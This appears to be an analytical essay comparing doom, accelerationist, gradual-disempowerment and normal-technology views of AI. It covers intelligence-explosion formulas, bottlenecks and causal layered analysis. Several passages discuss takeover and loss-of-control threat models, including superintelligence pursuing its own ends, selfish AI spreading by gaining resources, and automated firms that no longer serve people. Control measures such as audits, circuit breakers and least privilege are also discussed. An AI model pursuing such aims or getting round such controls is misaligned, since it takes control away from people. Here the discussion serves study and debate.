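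A cyberattack that uses AI then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because few people trust official information. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

This story doesn't require any AI system to want anything. Criminals, governments and companies do much of the damage, often using AI. Someone who holds the normal-technology view could agree about who does the damage and dispute only the ending. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, requires neither a cyberattack nor a collapse, and people could lose control of the economy while it is booming. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* classifies both scenarios as gradual loss of control, which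 it treats as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is in use, for example by ensuring that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is much more closely connected, so a local crisis can become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but not that they are irreversible, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh does not say how much accumulated damage would make recovery impossible, which makes her scenario difficult to turn into a forecast.

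Her distinction is more useful for deciding what to monitor. She recommends central control of advanced AI development to address decisive risk. For accumulative risk, she proposes a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for threats to the whole banking system. The distinction also gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about surveillance and misinformation now, because present harms could be early stages of a larger harm.

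### Markets and evolution as the steering force

Accelerationists often think that nobody needs to direct AI development. Andreessen's manifesto describes the market as a kind of intelligence that explores and adapts. Companies try many products, customers reward some of them, and profits pay for more of what worked. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee, which reaches consumers through farmers, shippers and baristas who mostly act in their own interest. On this reasoning, AI will become safer without a central plan, because few customers will pay for a system that lies to them or deletes their files.

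This argument is persuasive for faults that customers notice and can survive. Markets correct faults after some products fail, so they cannot correct a failure that kills everybody. They are also slow to correct harms to people who are not customers.

Other writers use the same mechanism to reach the opposite conclusion. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argues that evolutionary pressure generally favors selfish species, and that future AI systems are likely to be among them. This could happen without anyone designing a selfish system. If some AI systems are better at gaining resources and getting people to copy them, those systems will become more common. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describe a "production web" of automated companies that trade mainly with one another because this is faster. Eventually the companies no longer need people as workers or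 customers, and they have no business reason to protect human life. Critch personally estimates a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result, though this figure depends heavily on no one intervening.

Accelerationists and believers in gradual disempowerment therefore largely agree about what acts. They disagree about whether competition will still serve people who have little to sell. A market responds to whoever has money. In the example of the state with 90 in revenue, companies will keep making things for households if the government gives households enough of that money. Otherwise, they will make things for AI firms. So the optimistic outcome depends on a government that keeps redistributing wealth, which is hard to reconcile with seeing the state mainly as an obstacle.

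### People and organizations in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor think people and organizations will remain the agents. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay rejects "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", and predicts that a growing share of people's work will be controlling AI. In AI as Normal Technology, they also write that they want many of the limits on AI's power to stay outside the software. For example, improving its own design would not give a model a license to practice medicine or a bank's password.

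Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of control includes audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, as well as human approval of each decision. They also recommend the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires. Several of these measures would work even if the system had bad goals, so they do not require solving alignment first.

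*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which, on the author's reading, Narayanan foresees chief executives leaving most or all big decisions to AI. The author doubts that such a world would be normal. An executive who always follows AI's advice is formally in charge, but her actual control depends on whether she can tell when the advice is bad and whether her company could afford for her to ignore it.

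Scale makes this harder. Suppose an AI system makes 5,000 decisions a day, one in 1,000 of them is seriously wrong, and a human reviewer can check 50 chosen at random. The system makes about 100 serious mistakes every 20 days, and the reviewer finds about one of them. Spending limits and circuit breakers could keep those mistakes small without anyone having to find them all, but they also slow a company down or stop it from taking some profitable risks. If customers, insurers and regulators reward companies that accept these limits, people can stay in control of very capable AI. But if careful companies lose business to careless ones, managers will keep their titles while checking less and less, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

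## Whether progress is continuous or about to break

People may have decades or only a few years to put such limits in place, depending on how fast AI changes the world. No society has yet experienced AI that outthinks people, so forecasters reason by analogy, and the analogy they choose largely determines their forecast.

### The choice of comparison

People who hold the doom view often compare superhuman AI to a more intelligent species. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends mostly on what humans decide. Narayanan and Kapoor think utopians and doomers are both wrong to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They prefer to compare it to electricity and the internet.

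Each comparison rests on assumptions that need separate evidence. A species feeds itself and has its own interests, while today's AI systems depend on people for chips and power. Electricity did nothing useful until people built machines to run on it, and generators could not design better generators. The species comparison supports the claim that things could go very badly for the less intelligent side, but it is a poor guide to speed, because humans took tens of thousands of years to displace other animals. The claim that this could happen within a few years comes from the argument about recursive self-improvement.

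The choice of period matters too. The economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. A forecaster who starts from that record will expect AI to leave the trend roughly unchanged, as electricity and computers did. But over the past million years growth has sped up a great deal. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) cites a 1993 finding by the economist Michael Kremer that the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. That loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children. AI could restore it if better technology once again produced more researchers.

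### Transformationalists and sceptics

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different philosophies of history, and only secondarily because they disagree about the technology. It groups people by whether they expect AI to transform society, setting aside whether they think AI will help or harm people. Strong "transformationalists" consider the transformation inevitable, and weak ones consider it only likely. Among the sceptics, who doubt it, weak sceptics will forecast the distant future but expect slower change, while strong sceptics think such forecasts have little value. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead.

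Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions they think science cannot settle. One is whether intelligence can exist outside biology. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn doubted that anyone could build something as poorly understood as intelligence or consciousness. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate, noted that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. This question probably matters least for forecasting, because a machine that designs better machines will change the world whether or not philosophers consider it intelligent.

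Another question is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Most historians and social scientists avoid very long time spans, so those who study them have developed their own methods, which other scholars rarely accept. The last question is whether innovation will accelerate, continue steadily or stall. Fisher and Severini describe innovation as a contest between new ideas and new bottlenecks. They cite a well-known study that found research productivity halves about every 13 years, so each new idea takes more research than the last.

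They conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, especially those who claim to be certain. That is fair, but a sceptic who is confident that progress will stay continuous also needs answers to the last two questions. The question about innovation is also less philosophical than they suggest, because economists have turned it into a formula whose quantities can be measured, though not yet very well.

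### From Vinge to *AI 2027*

The belief in a coming break is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from how fast coal output doubled, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, argued that a technological singularity was more certain than how it would arrive. Ten years later he named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating technology, machines that improve their own intelligence, and people's desire to beat their competitors.

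The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to strengthen the argument. He accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then leveling off, but he thought every technology prepares the way for a steeper successor, so progress as a whole stays exponential and leads to a singularity in the mid-2040s. Theodore Modis, who had supplied much of Kurzweil's data, replied that the whole curve might be the lower half of one large S-curve.

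Past data can hardly show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. In the usual S-curve, a quantity A grows at the relative rate k(1 − A/K), where k is the exponential rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1 percent of the ceiling, it grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate, and the two curves look the same. A forecaster therefore has to know the ceiling to predict when the curve will bend, and the ceiling is hard to estimate. Modis himself fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of people, but about 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

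*AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander co-wrote, relies on a mechanism instead of a curve. The statistician I. J. Good described this mechanism in 1965. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. In *AI 2027*, as Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarizes it, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation inside its laboratory. Superhuman AI researchers watch the company's training experiments and stop the weak ones early, which frees computing power for the promising ones. This produces better models, which do better research. People then give AI more and more autonomy. *AI 2027* presents this as a forecast and does not endorse the choices people make in it.

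The story could be true even if every technology follows an S-curve, as long as the ceiling is high. But it requires that laboratory research can go a long way without lessons from outside. Second Thoughts contrasts AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed three hours to become better at chess than any human, because it could practice against itself. Waymo's cars have been in development for some 20 years, because engineers had to learn from real streets. *AI 2027* treats AI research as mostly like chess, while Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is like driving. Engineers can quickly find out whether a change makes a model cheaper to train, but finding out whether it makes the model a good lawyer takes much longer.

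### Why electricity took decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Researchers improve the underlying methods, such as language models. Companies turn these into products, such as coding agents. Early adopters try the products and gradually learn to use them well. Finally, organizations and laws adapt, which is the slowest stage and in their view takes decades.

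Their main example is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric power source and left the rest alone, which did not work well. Over about 40 years, they learned to send power wherever they needed it and arrange the building around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

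In this account the later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers need feedback from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that the health software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also warn that adoption figures can be misleading. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use made up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

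The factory example is persuasive about old organizations, but new ones have no belts to replace. Second Thoughts suggests that AI may also adapt itself to a workplace, which electricity could not do, and that start-ups may ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws. The argument from slow adoption is weakest inside AI companies, which need no persuading to use AI, and the loop in *AI 2027* requires only one of them. So AI could improve very fast in a laboratory while the rest of the economy changed slowly. The two accounts conflict mainly over whether a superintelligence would then have to wait for people to adopt it.

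Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can be far better than people at everything that matters. They think chance plays so large a part in elections, for instance, that trained human forecasters already predict them about as well as possible. They may be right about elections, but an AI system could cause a boom or a catastrophe by being far better than people at some other tasks, such as chip design or hacking, without being able to predict elections.

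### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Economists describe research with a formula that appears in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), among other works:

growth rate of A = k · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case AI software, E is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

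In most industries, E comes from outside. Better generators did not create more electrical engineers, so the electricity industry had to recruit them. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises, so steady progress requires more and more people.

AI may be different once it can do all the research. If engineers make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. E is then proportional to A, and replacing E with cA gives a growth rate of k · c^λ · A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal.

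Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ exceeds β by 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so the next two take 8.5 and 6 months. The first five take just under three years, and under the formula, infinitely many more follow in another seven months. If λ is 0.5 below β, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the first five take more than 11 years.

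Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which has to be above 1 for growth to accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate to several earlier ones.

| Field studied | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (another estimate) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
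| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. The evidence is therefore compatible with either an explosion or fading progress.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast an explosion could be. Averaging estimates from three fields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ is at most 1. Halving both λ and β leaves their ratio unchanged but lengthens the time from about a year and a half to about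 32 months. So people who agree that growth would accelerate can still disagree a lot about the timing.

The estimates could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when companies were also using far more computing power, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including these would raise the ratio.

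Tadepalli objects to the assumption that more copies can make up for less ability, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore requires AI both to get more work out of each chip and to take over a growing share of research tasks. In his simulations, both happened fast enough for an explosion in 49 percent of cases. He warns that this is not a probability, because it only reflects how he spread his inputs over the published evidence. The rate at which AI becomes more efficient accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty.

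No real quantity can become infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to. The practical question is how far AI would improve before something stopped it. Ord emphasizes the time needed for each round of improvement, which economists' models usually leave out. The formula can reach infinity only if rounds become ever shorter, but training a leading model can take three months or more. With four three-month rounds a year, AI's abilities would grow 16-fold if each round doubled them and 10,000-fold if each multiplied them by ten. A minimum time per round therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows a very large jump.

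### Bottlenecks

The formula assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest unchanged. The time needed falls from 1 to (1 − p) + p/s, so the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does its share of the work 100 times faster, the total speed-up is about 2 times when that share is 50 percent, 9 times when it is 90 percent and 50 times when it is 99 percent. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the total speed-up could not exceed 1/(1 − p), where p is AI's share of the work. That limit is 10 times when the share is 90 percent.

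Much of the disagreement is about p, the share of the work that AI speeds up. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with, and thinks AI hardly speeds up the rest, such as finding out what customers need. If p is one-third, making that part a hundred times faster makes the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. In *AI 2027*, p for AI research approaches 1.

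The formula also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do no other work. Suppose a laboratory automates 90 percent of its work and moves everyone to the remaining 10 percent. If ten times as many people could finish that part in a tenth of the time, the total speed-up would be about 53 instead of 9. Extra people usually don't help that much, since ten people cannot make one experiment run ten times faster. But moving people should help somewhat, so the formula is probably too pessimistic about tasks that people can share.

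Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers them the main reason economists expect so much less from AI than its developers do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model of the American economy in which every task is essential. When they assume that AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by contrast, finds that a decade of fast-growing AI research could bring more technological progress than 300 years at the ordinary pace.

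Jones and Tonetti based their assumptions about the speed of automation on past machines, so their model cannot test whether AI will be like past machines. They also used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks each industry had automated in a given year, a step they call heroic. Still, their work shows that even if AI breaks with the past, the effects might take decades to reach the whole economy.

Bottlenecks matter less if AI removes them quickly. If the share of tasks that only people can do halves every year, the maximum speed-up doubles every year, from tenfold to 20-fold to 40-fold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the last bottleneck, so even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the remaining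 1 percent would prevent an explosion. This holds only if people keep checking despite competitive pressure.

The most important bottleneck in AI research may be computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues report that an explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. Nobody knows whether they do, and researchers can sometimes predict from small tests how a method will work at full scale. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considers the most uncertain part of the loop to be how much algorithmic research speeds up as models improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), co-written by two METR researchers, examines when AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

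Bottlenecks are also less reassuring about harm than about growth. A hospital needs doctors, drugs and electricity, but an attacker can close it by cutting off just one of them. Jones therefore thinks weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. The economic case for slow growth is a good answer to predictions of sudden wealth, but only a partial answer to the doom view.

### What Narayanan thinks would change his mind

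Narayanan gave the fullest recent defense of continuity in a keynote at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he argues that the normal-technology view is correct unless a future discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement, makes AI's effects very different from those of the past. He and Kapoor gave self-improvement a smaller role in their 2025 guide, where they argued that their thesis would hold even if it happened.

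He does not think self-improvement alone would be enough, because he distinguishes four things that many people in AI expect to arrive together: AI that builds its successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A company could claim the first when its model had merely suggested many small changes, tested them and kept the ones that worked, which programs have done for years. Replacing the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas improve AI would be very different. No laboratory can speed up the clinical trials for a new drug, which often take 10 to 15 years.

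Narayanan expects AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a model faster and more efficient. He thinks creativity will be much harder, because researchers barely know how to test it. Tadepalli reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of his simulations. But he measured capability largely by the length of the software and research tasks that models complete, and such tasks are often easy to check. If Narayanan is right about judgment and creativity, that measure overstates AI's share of research.

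In the talk he accepted that there might be a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, but he thought language models were nowhere near producing the great insights that connect distant fields. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came four months later, and it is hard to call that a narrow exception. But mathematicians can check a proof, so this one doesn't refute his claim about work that nobody can easily check.

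He gives no threshold at which he would abandon the framework. By his reasoning, a company's announcement that it had achieved self-improvement would not count as evidence against it, but AI that replaced human judgment across research, or an economy reorganized within months, presumably would. That stronger evidence arrives only after the break. The delay matters little if the worst outcome is a rough period for workers, but a great deal if it is a takeover.

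His forecast is hard to test because it is partly a plan. He thinks a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, and he wants governments to prevent it. He hopes people working with AI can then stay ahead of AI working alone.

### Growth as a moral aim

The discussion so far has been about the trend of progress, not whether progress is good. Vinge expected explosive progress and worried about it. Andreessen fears stagnation, so he evidently doesn't believe growth will continue on its own.

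"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" treats growth almost as a duty. Andreessen argues that societies must grow or die, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth because populations and natural resources are limited. He lists "existential risk" and "sustainability" among the names of a long campaign against technology. He also argues that slowing AI causes deaths, and calls preventing an AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote his description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and complain that writers like him treat AI less as a technology than as something that will dissolve flawed human institutions and leave only pure progress.

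Andreessen believes that good things come from growth, which makes growth valuable for its results. The past two centuries support him, since growth paid for medicine, schools and longer lives. But in Critch and Russell's production web of automated companies, output could soar while people gained nothing. Andreessen can reply that markets have always ended up serving customers, though until now most customers also earned wages.

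Effective accelerationism goes further. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favors systems that capture and use more energy, that life and civilization are such systems, and that people should help the process along. One objection is that a tendency in nature is not a reason to assist it, since tumors also grow by capturing energy. Accelerationists can answer that societies that refuse to grow will lose to those that grow, but this only predicts which societies will survive and gives no reason to help them. The principle also favors machines over people if machines turn out to use energy better. Some in the movement accept this, which means giving up the manifesto's promise that growth is for people's benefit.

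Risk is a problem even for someone who values growth highly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2024 result by Jones that if each extra dollar adds less to well-being than the one before, explosive growth has only a finite value and cannot make up for even a small chance of existential catastrophe. This is too strong as a general rule. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person's life is worth 5 to them at today's income and could never be worth more than 6, however rich they became. They should then accept a gamble between unlimited wealth and death if 6(1 − p) > 5, where p is the chance of death, which means accepting any risk below one in six.

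Accelerationists reasonably reply that AI might bring longer lives as well as more money. If it doubled the human lifespan, the prize could be worth 12, and the same person should accept a risk of up to 7 in 12. But that calculation counts only the person who takes the gamble. Extinction would also kill everyone who had refused it and prevent all later generations from living. The more weight someone gives to those people, the less risk they can accept for faster growth.

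## Reading the rival views in four layers

People who argue about AI often talk past each other because one is discussing a statistic and the other a story about progress. In *Poststructuralism as method*, the futurist Sohail Inayatullah (1998) proposed causal layered analysis, which separates the two by studying an issue at four levels: the litany, social causes, worldview, and myth or metaphor.

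### How the method works

The litany consists of the trends and problems people hear about in the news, which are often exaggerated and rarely connected to one another. Its evidence is figures and headlines. Inayatullah thinks this layer leaves people feeling helpless or waiting for the government to act.

At the layer of social causes, which later writers usually call the system, analysts explain the litany through economics, politics and history. Policy institutes and newspaper opinion pages publish much of this analysis. Their writers may dispute a figure but seldom dispute the shared framing of the problem.

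To find a worldview, an analyst looks for assumptions that stay the same whoever is involved, and asks how people with other assumptions would frame the issue. The evidence is mostly in the language, including what a writer treats as too obvious to argue for. Myths and metaphors are the stories and images that give a worldview its emotional force. *Patterns of Patterns* (Corneli, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) lists philosophy and critical theory as typical sources for worldviews, and poetry, art and anthropology for myths. A myth in this sense may be true. *Duck, You Sucker! Causal Layered Analysis and Philosophy of Science*, a post on a University of Turku blog, adds that a myth need not be unconscious, since some philosophers have spelled out theirs many times.

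Inayatullah gives the example of a 1993 workshop in Thailand about Bangkok's traffic. At the litany layer, the problem was congestion and pollution, and the solution was to hire transport consultants. At the next layer, the city had too few roads and should build more. When participants turned to worldviews, they blamed a model of growth, inherited partly from colonial times, that concentrated wealth in the capital and treated rural people as idiots. One solution was then to spread the economy out so that people would not feel they had to leave home. Another was to find new leaders and new metaphors for what it means to be Thai.

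Each deeper layer changed the remedy and who would have to act. Inayatullah insists that analysts then return to the upper layers, because otherwise they end up with "better categories and not wiser policies". In Bangkok, for instance, a new respect for rural life would have to lead to decisions about where to invest.

He uses the method to "undefine" the future, not to predict it. That means showing people that familiar categories are choices, so that they can imagine alternatives. He asks, for example, why experts forecast "population" rather than "community". Because the method is not meant to forecast, it would be unfair to criticize it for failing to do so, but it also cannot show by itself which forecast about AI is right.

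### A published application to AI

Dufva and Slotte Dufva (2020), in *The itching back of a cyborg*, applied the method to the slogan that AI is the new electricity, which the computer scientist Andrew Ng made popular. At the system layer they found the belief that AI makes industries more competitive and so benefits everyone. They called the worldview "capitalism on steroids" because it takes endless economic growth for granted. At the myth layer they found the idea of a universal cure. They linked this to the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison, since popular culture mostly shows technology either saving humanity or destroying it.

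Their evidence included a 2019 report for the European Commission, which opened with "Don't Panic!" and warned that resisting AI would only make adapting to it more expensive. The passage supports their reading well because it treats the technology as fixed and lets people choose only how to adjust.

Dufva and Slotte Dufva then worked back up through the layers from other myths. If AI is one part of an ecosystem, humans are no longer at the center of the worldview, and the development of AI depends on social, political and planetary systems. The new litany is that AI is "one piece of the puzzle". The exercise produced some new questions, such as what feelings a smart home encourages in its residents, but hardly any policies. They say they only meant to illustrate the process.

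### Four texts in four layers

The table below applies the method to one text for each of four views. Every cell is based on a passage in the text named at the top of its column. Cells that interpret the passage rather than restate it are marked "inferred".

| Layer | Doom: MIRI, *The Problem* | Accelerationist: Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | Gradual disempowerment: Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment* | Normal technology: Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* |
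|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litany | Extinction is more than 90 percent likely unless governments act | Pessimists and regulators are causing stagnation | Pay for labor, about 60 percent of output for over a century, could collapse | 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 percent of working hours |
| System | Companies want "goal-oriented behavior" because it is useful, and training produces goals nobody chose | Intelligence, energy and abundance increase one another through the "techno-capital machine" | Competition replaces people, so institutions have less reason to serve them | Researchers improve methods, companies make products, and organizations adapt last |
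| Worldview | A more capable agent will win, and keeping humans is unlikely to be its "most efficient solution" (inferred) | More technology can solve any material problem | Institutions serve people mostly because they need them | People and organizations act, and AI is their tool |
| Myth | Stockfish, the chess opponent that nobody can beat (inferred) | The Philosopher's Stone, which turns base matter into gold | The oil state, whose rulers can do without their people (inferred) | Electricity, a powerful force that people learned to use (inferred) |

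The bottom row needs the most defense. For the doom view, the unbeatable opponent is closer to what MIRI wrote than the story a reader might expect, the old one about a creature that turns on its maker. The creature in those stories often resents its maker, whereas the chess engine Stockfish wins without resenting anyone. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) follows the old story from Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend, to the Terminator films, and suggests that it may explain the dispute between doomers and accelerationists.

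Andreessen roughly analyzes his opponents in this way. As Oldenburg and Papyshev point out, he associates people who worry about technology with Frankenstein and the Terminator, which makes their worry look like a story they have absorbed. He then offers his own magical story, in which AI is the Philosopher's Stone.

Kulveit and colleagues do not rely on one dominant image. Kasirzadeh uses the frog in slowly heating water, which is more memorable than the oil state but has different implications. The frog could jump out at any time and dies because it doesn't notice the danger, whereas the citizens of an oil state may understand their position and still lack the power to change it. An analyst who picks the frog will recommend better monitoring, and one who picks the oil state will recommend protecting people's leverage.

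The frog story is also false. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs stayed in slowly heated water only if he had removed their brains. Jedlička's objection to the gradual scenarios is essentially that people would jump out too. But how frogs behave is no evidence of how societies behave, so correcting the biology doesn't answer Kasirzadeh's argument.

The accelerationist column would look different with another text in it. Andreessen's manifesto and the essay by Mechanize's founders on the inevitability of automation support similar policies with nearly opposite pictures of human agency. The manifesto's heroes are entrepreneurs who build the future by effort and ambition. The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship with a captain. Barriers may delay the water, but it gets to the bottom anyway. If the essay is right,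 it is hard to see how entrepreneurs could change the outcome.

The stream analogy also supports Mechanize less than it first appears to. Gravity makes water run downhill, but engineers dam and divert streams, and people who live in the valley care a great deal about where the water goes.

### Where the views part

This section treats two views as diverging at the first layer, reading from the top down, where one side has to deny something the other asserts. A difference in emphasis does not count.

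By this test, MIRI and Andreessen largely agree until the worldview layer. MIRI can accept that regulation has slowed some industries, and Andreessen can accept that companies are racing to build better AI. At the system layer, both expect AI to speed up science enormously, and both think that markets push companies towards more capable systems. At the worldview layer, Andreessen calls AI an "intelligence multiplier" that adds to what people can do, while MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue ends of its own. Schmer-Galunder writes that doomers and accelerationists both accept that AGI is inevitable. That is too strong for MIRI, which is campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but Schmer-Galunder is right that both sides believe intelligence is enormously powerful.

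MIRI disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor at an earlier layer, the system layer. MIRI expects AI to become superhuman inside laboratories, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow feedback from real use to limit what laboratories can do. At the worldview layer, Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Andreessen, since all three see AI as a tool. But at the system layer, they consider regulators necessary, while he considers them an obstacle.

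Kulveit and colleagues also disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor at the system layer, over whether competition will erode human control faster than institutions can restore it. This disagreement is unusual because they share much of the underlying worldview, in which companies and states matter more than any machine's intentions.

Kulveit and colleagues' view may be fully compatible with MIRI's. Someone could believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone and also that, if nobody builds one for 50 years, people will slowly lose influence in the meantime. The two groups compete for attention and funding more than they contradict each other.

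A disagreement at a lower layer isn't necessarily harder to settle. Researchers can run experiments on whether AI systems pursue aims that outlast their tasks, which is a question in the worldview layer. It may take decades to find out whether competition erodes human control, even though that question is in the system layer.

The upward part of the method works on these texts too. Suppose someone replaces the oil state with a pensioner, whom a rich country supports although it no longer needs her work. In the worldview that goes with this image, people have a claim on institutions because of their rights rather than their usefulness. At the system layer, the important question is then what protects those rights, such as votes, courts and property. The headlines to watch would cover layoffs, but also who owns AI companies and whether governments keep their promises to people without jobs.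 This exercise suggests things people could measure and defend, though it doesn't make a good outcome more likely.

### Determinism in three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev used a related method to compare MIRI's problem statement, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy, each a manifesto-like text from a different group. They compared the texts on four dimensions: the future hoped for or feared, its social order and values, the role of science and technology, and how much is left to human choice. They drew on Sheila Jasanoff's idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared visions of a desirable future that institutions adopt and act on.

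Their main finding is that all three texts rely on some form of determinism. MIRI expects catastrophe unless governments cooperate to create a global "off switch" for superintelligence. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory, but he treats free markets and innovation as the only path to prosperity. DAIR's researchers expect AI to reproduce existing inequality unless communities organize and help lead research.

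MIRI and DAIR both attach an "unless" to their predictions, and both think people can still change the outcome. This is no more fatalistic than a doctor saying that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge these openings but still call the texts deterministic. They have shown something narrower but still useful, which is that each text offers essentially one way to avoid the outcome, the one its authors already favored.

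Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves propose "pragmatic" governance, in which officials collect evidence of harms that have already occurred, try out policies on a small scale and revise them. They compare this to nuclear regulators, who tightened safety rules after accidents. But they concede that an AI catastrophe might leave nobody with a second chance to learn, and they leave open whether the nuclear comparison holds. This is a large concession, because much of the disagreement between MIRI and the defenders of the normal-technology view is over that question.

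### Whether two analysts would agree

The table would be more convincing if analysts working separately filled it in the same way, but some evidence suggests they would not. *Love, Power, and Spirit* (Milojević and Inayatullah, 2026) applies causal layered analysis to the relationship between humans and AI. It puts "late-stage capitalism" at the system layer, while Dufva and Slotte Dufva put "capitalism on steroids" at the worldview layer. Its myths are the "surveillance monster" and the "bureaucratic assistant", neither of which is much like a universal cure. An earlier analysis, *To Augment Human Capacity* (Farrow, 2019), connects the origins of AI to a human drive to extend people's abilities and gain an advantage.

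These authors did not all analyze the same material, so this is not a clean test, but placing capitalism in different layers is still a fairly large disagreement. Milojević and Inayatullah also list "algorithmic violence" in the litany, the layer of data and headlines. They use the phrase for harms ranging from military targeting software to online forms that have no option for someone born in Yugoslavia. Few newspapers would call a missing option on a form violence, so the analysts' own worldview has already affected the layer that is supposed to need the least interpretation.

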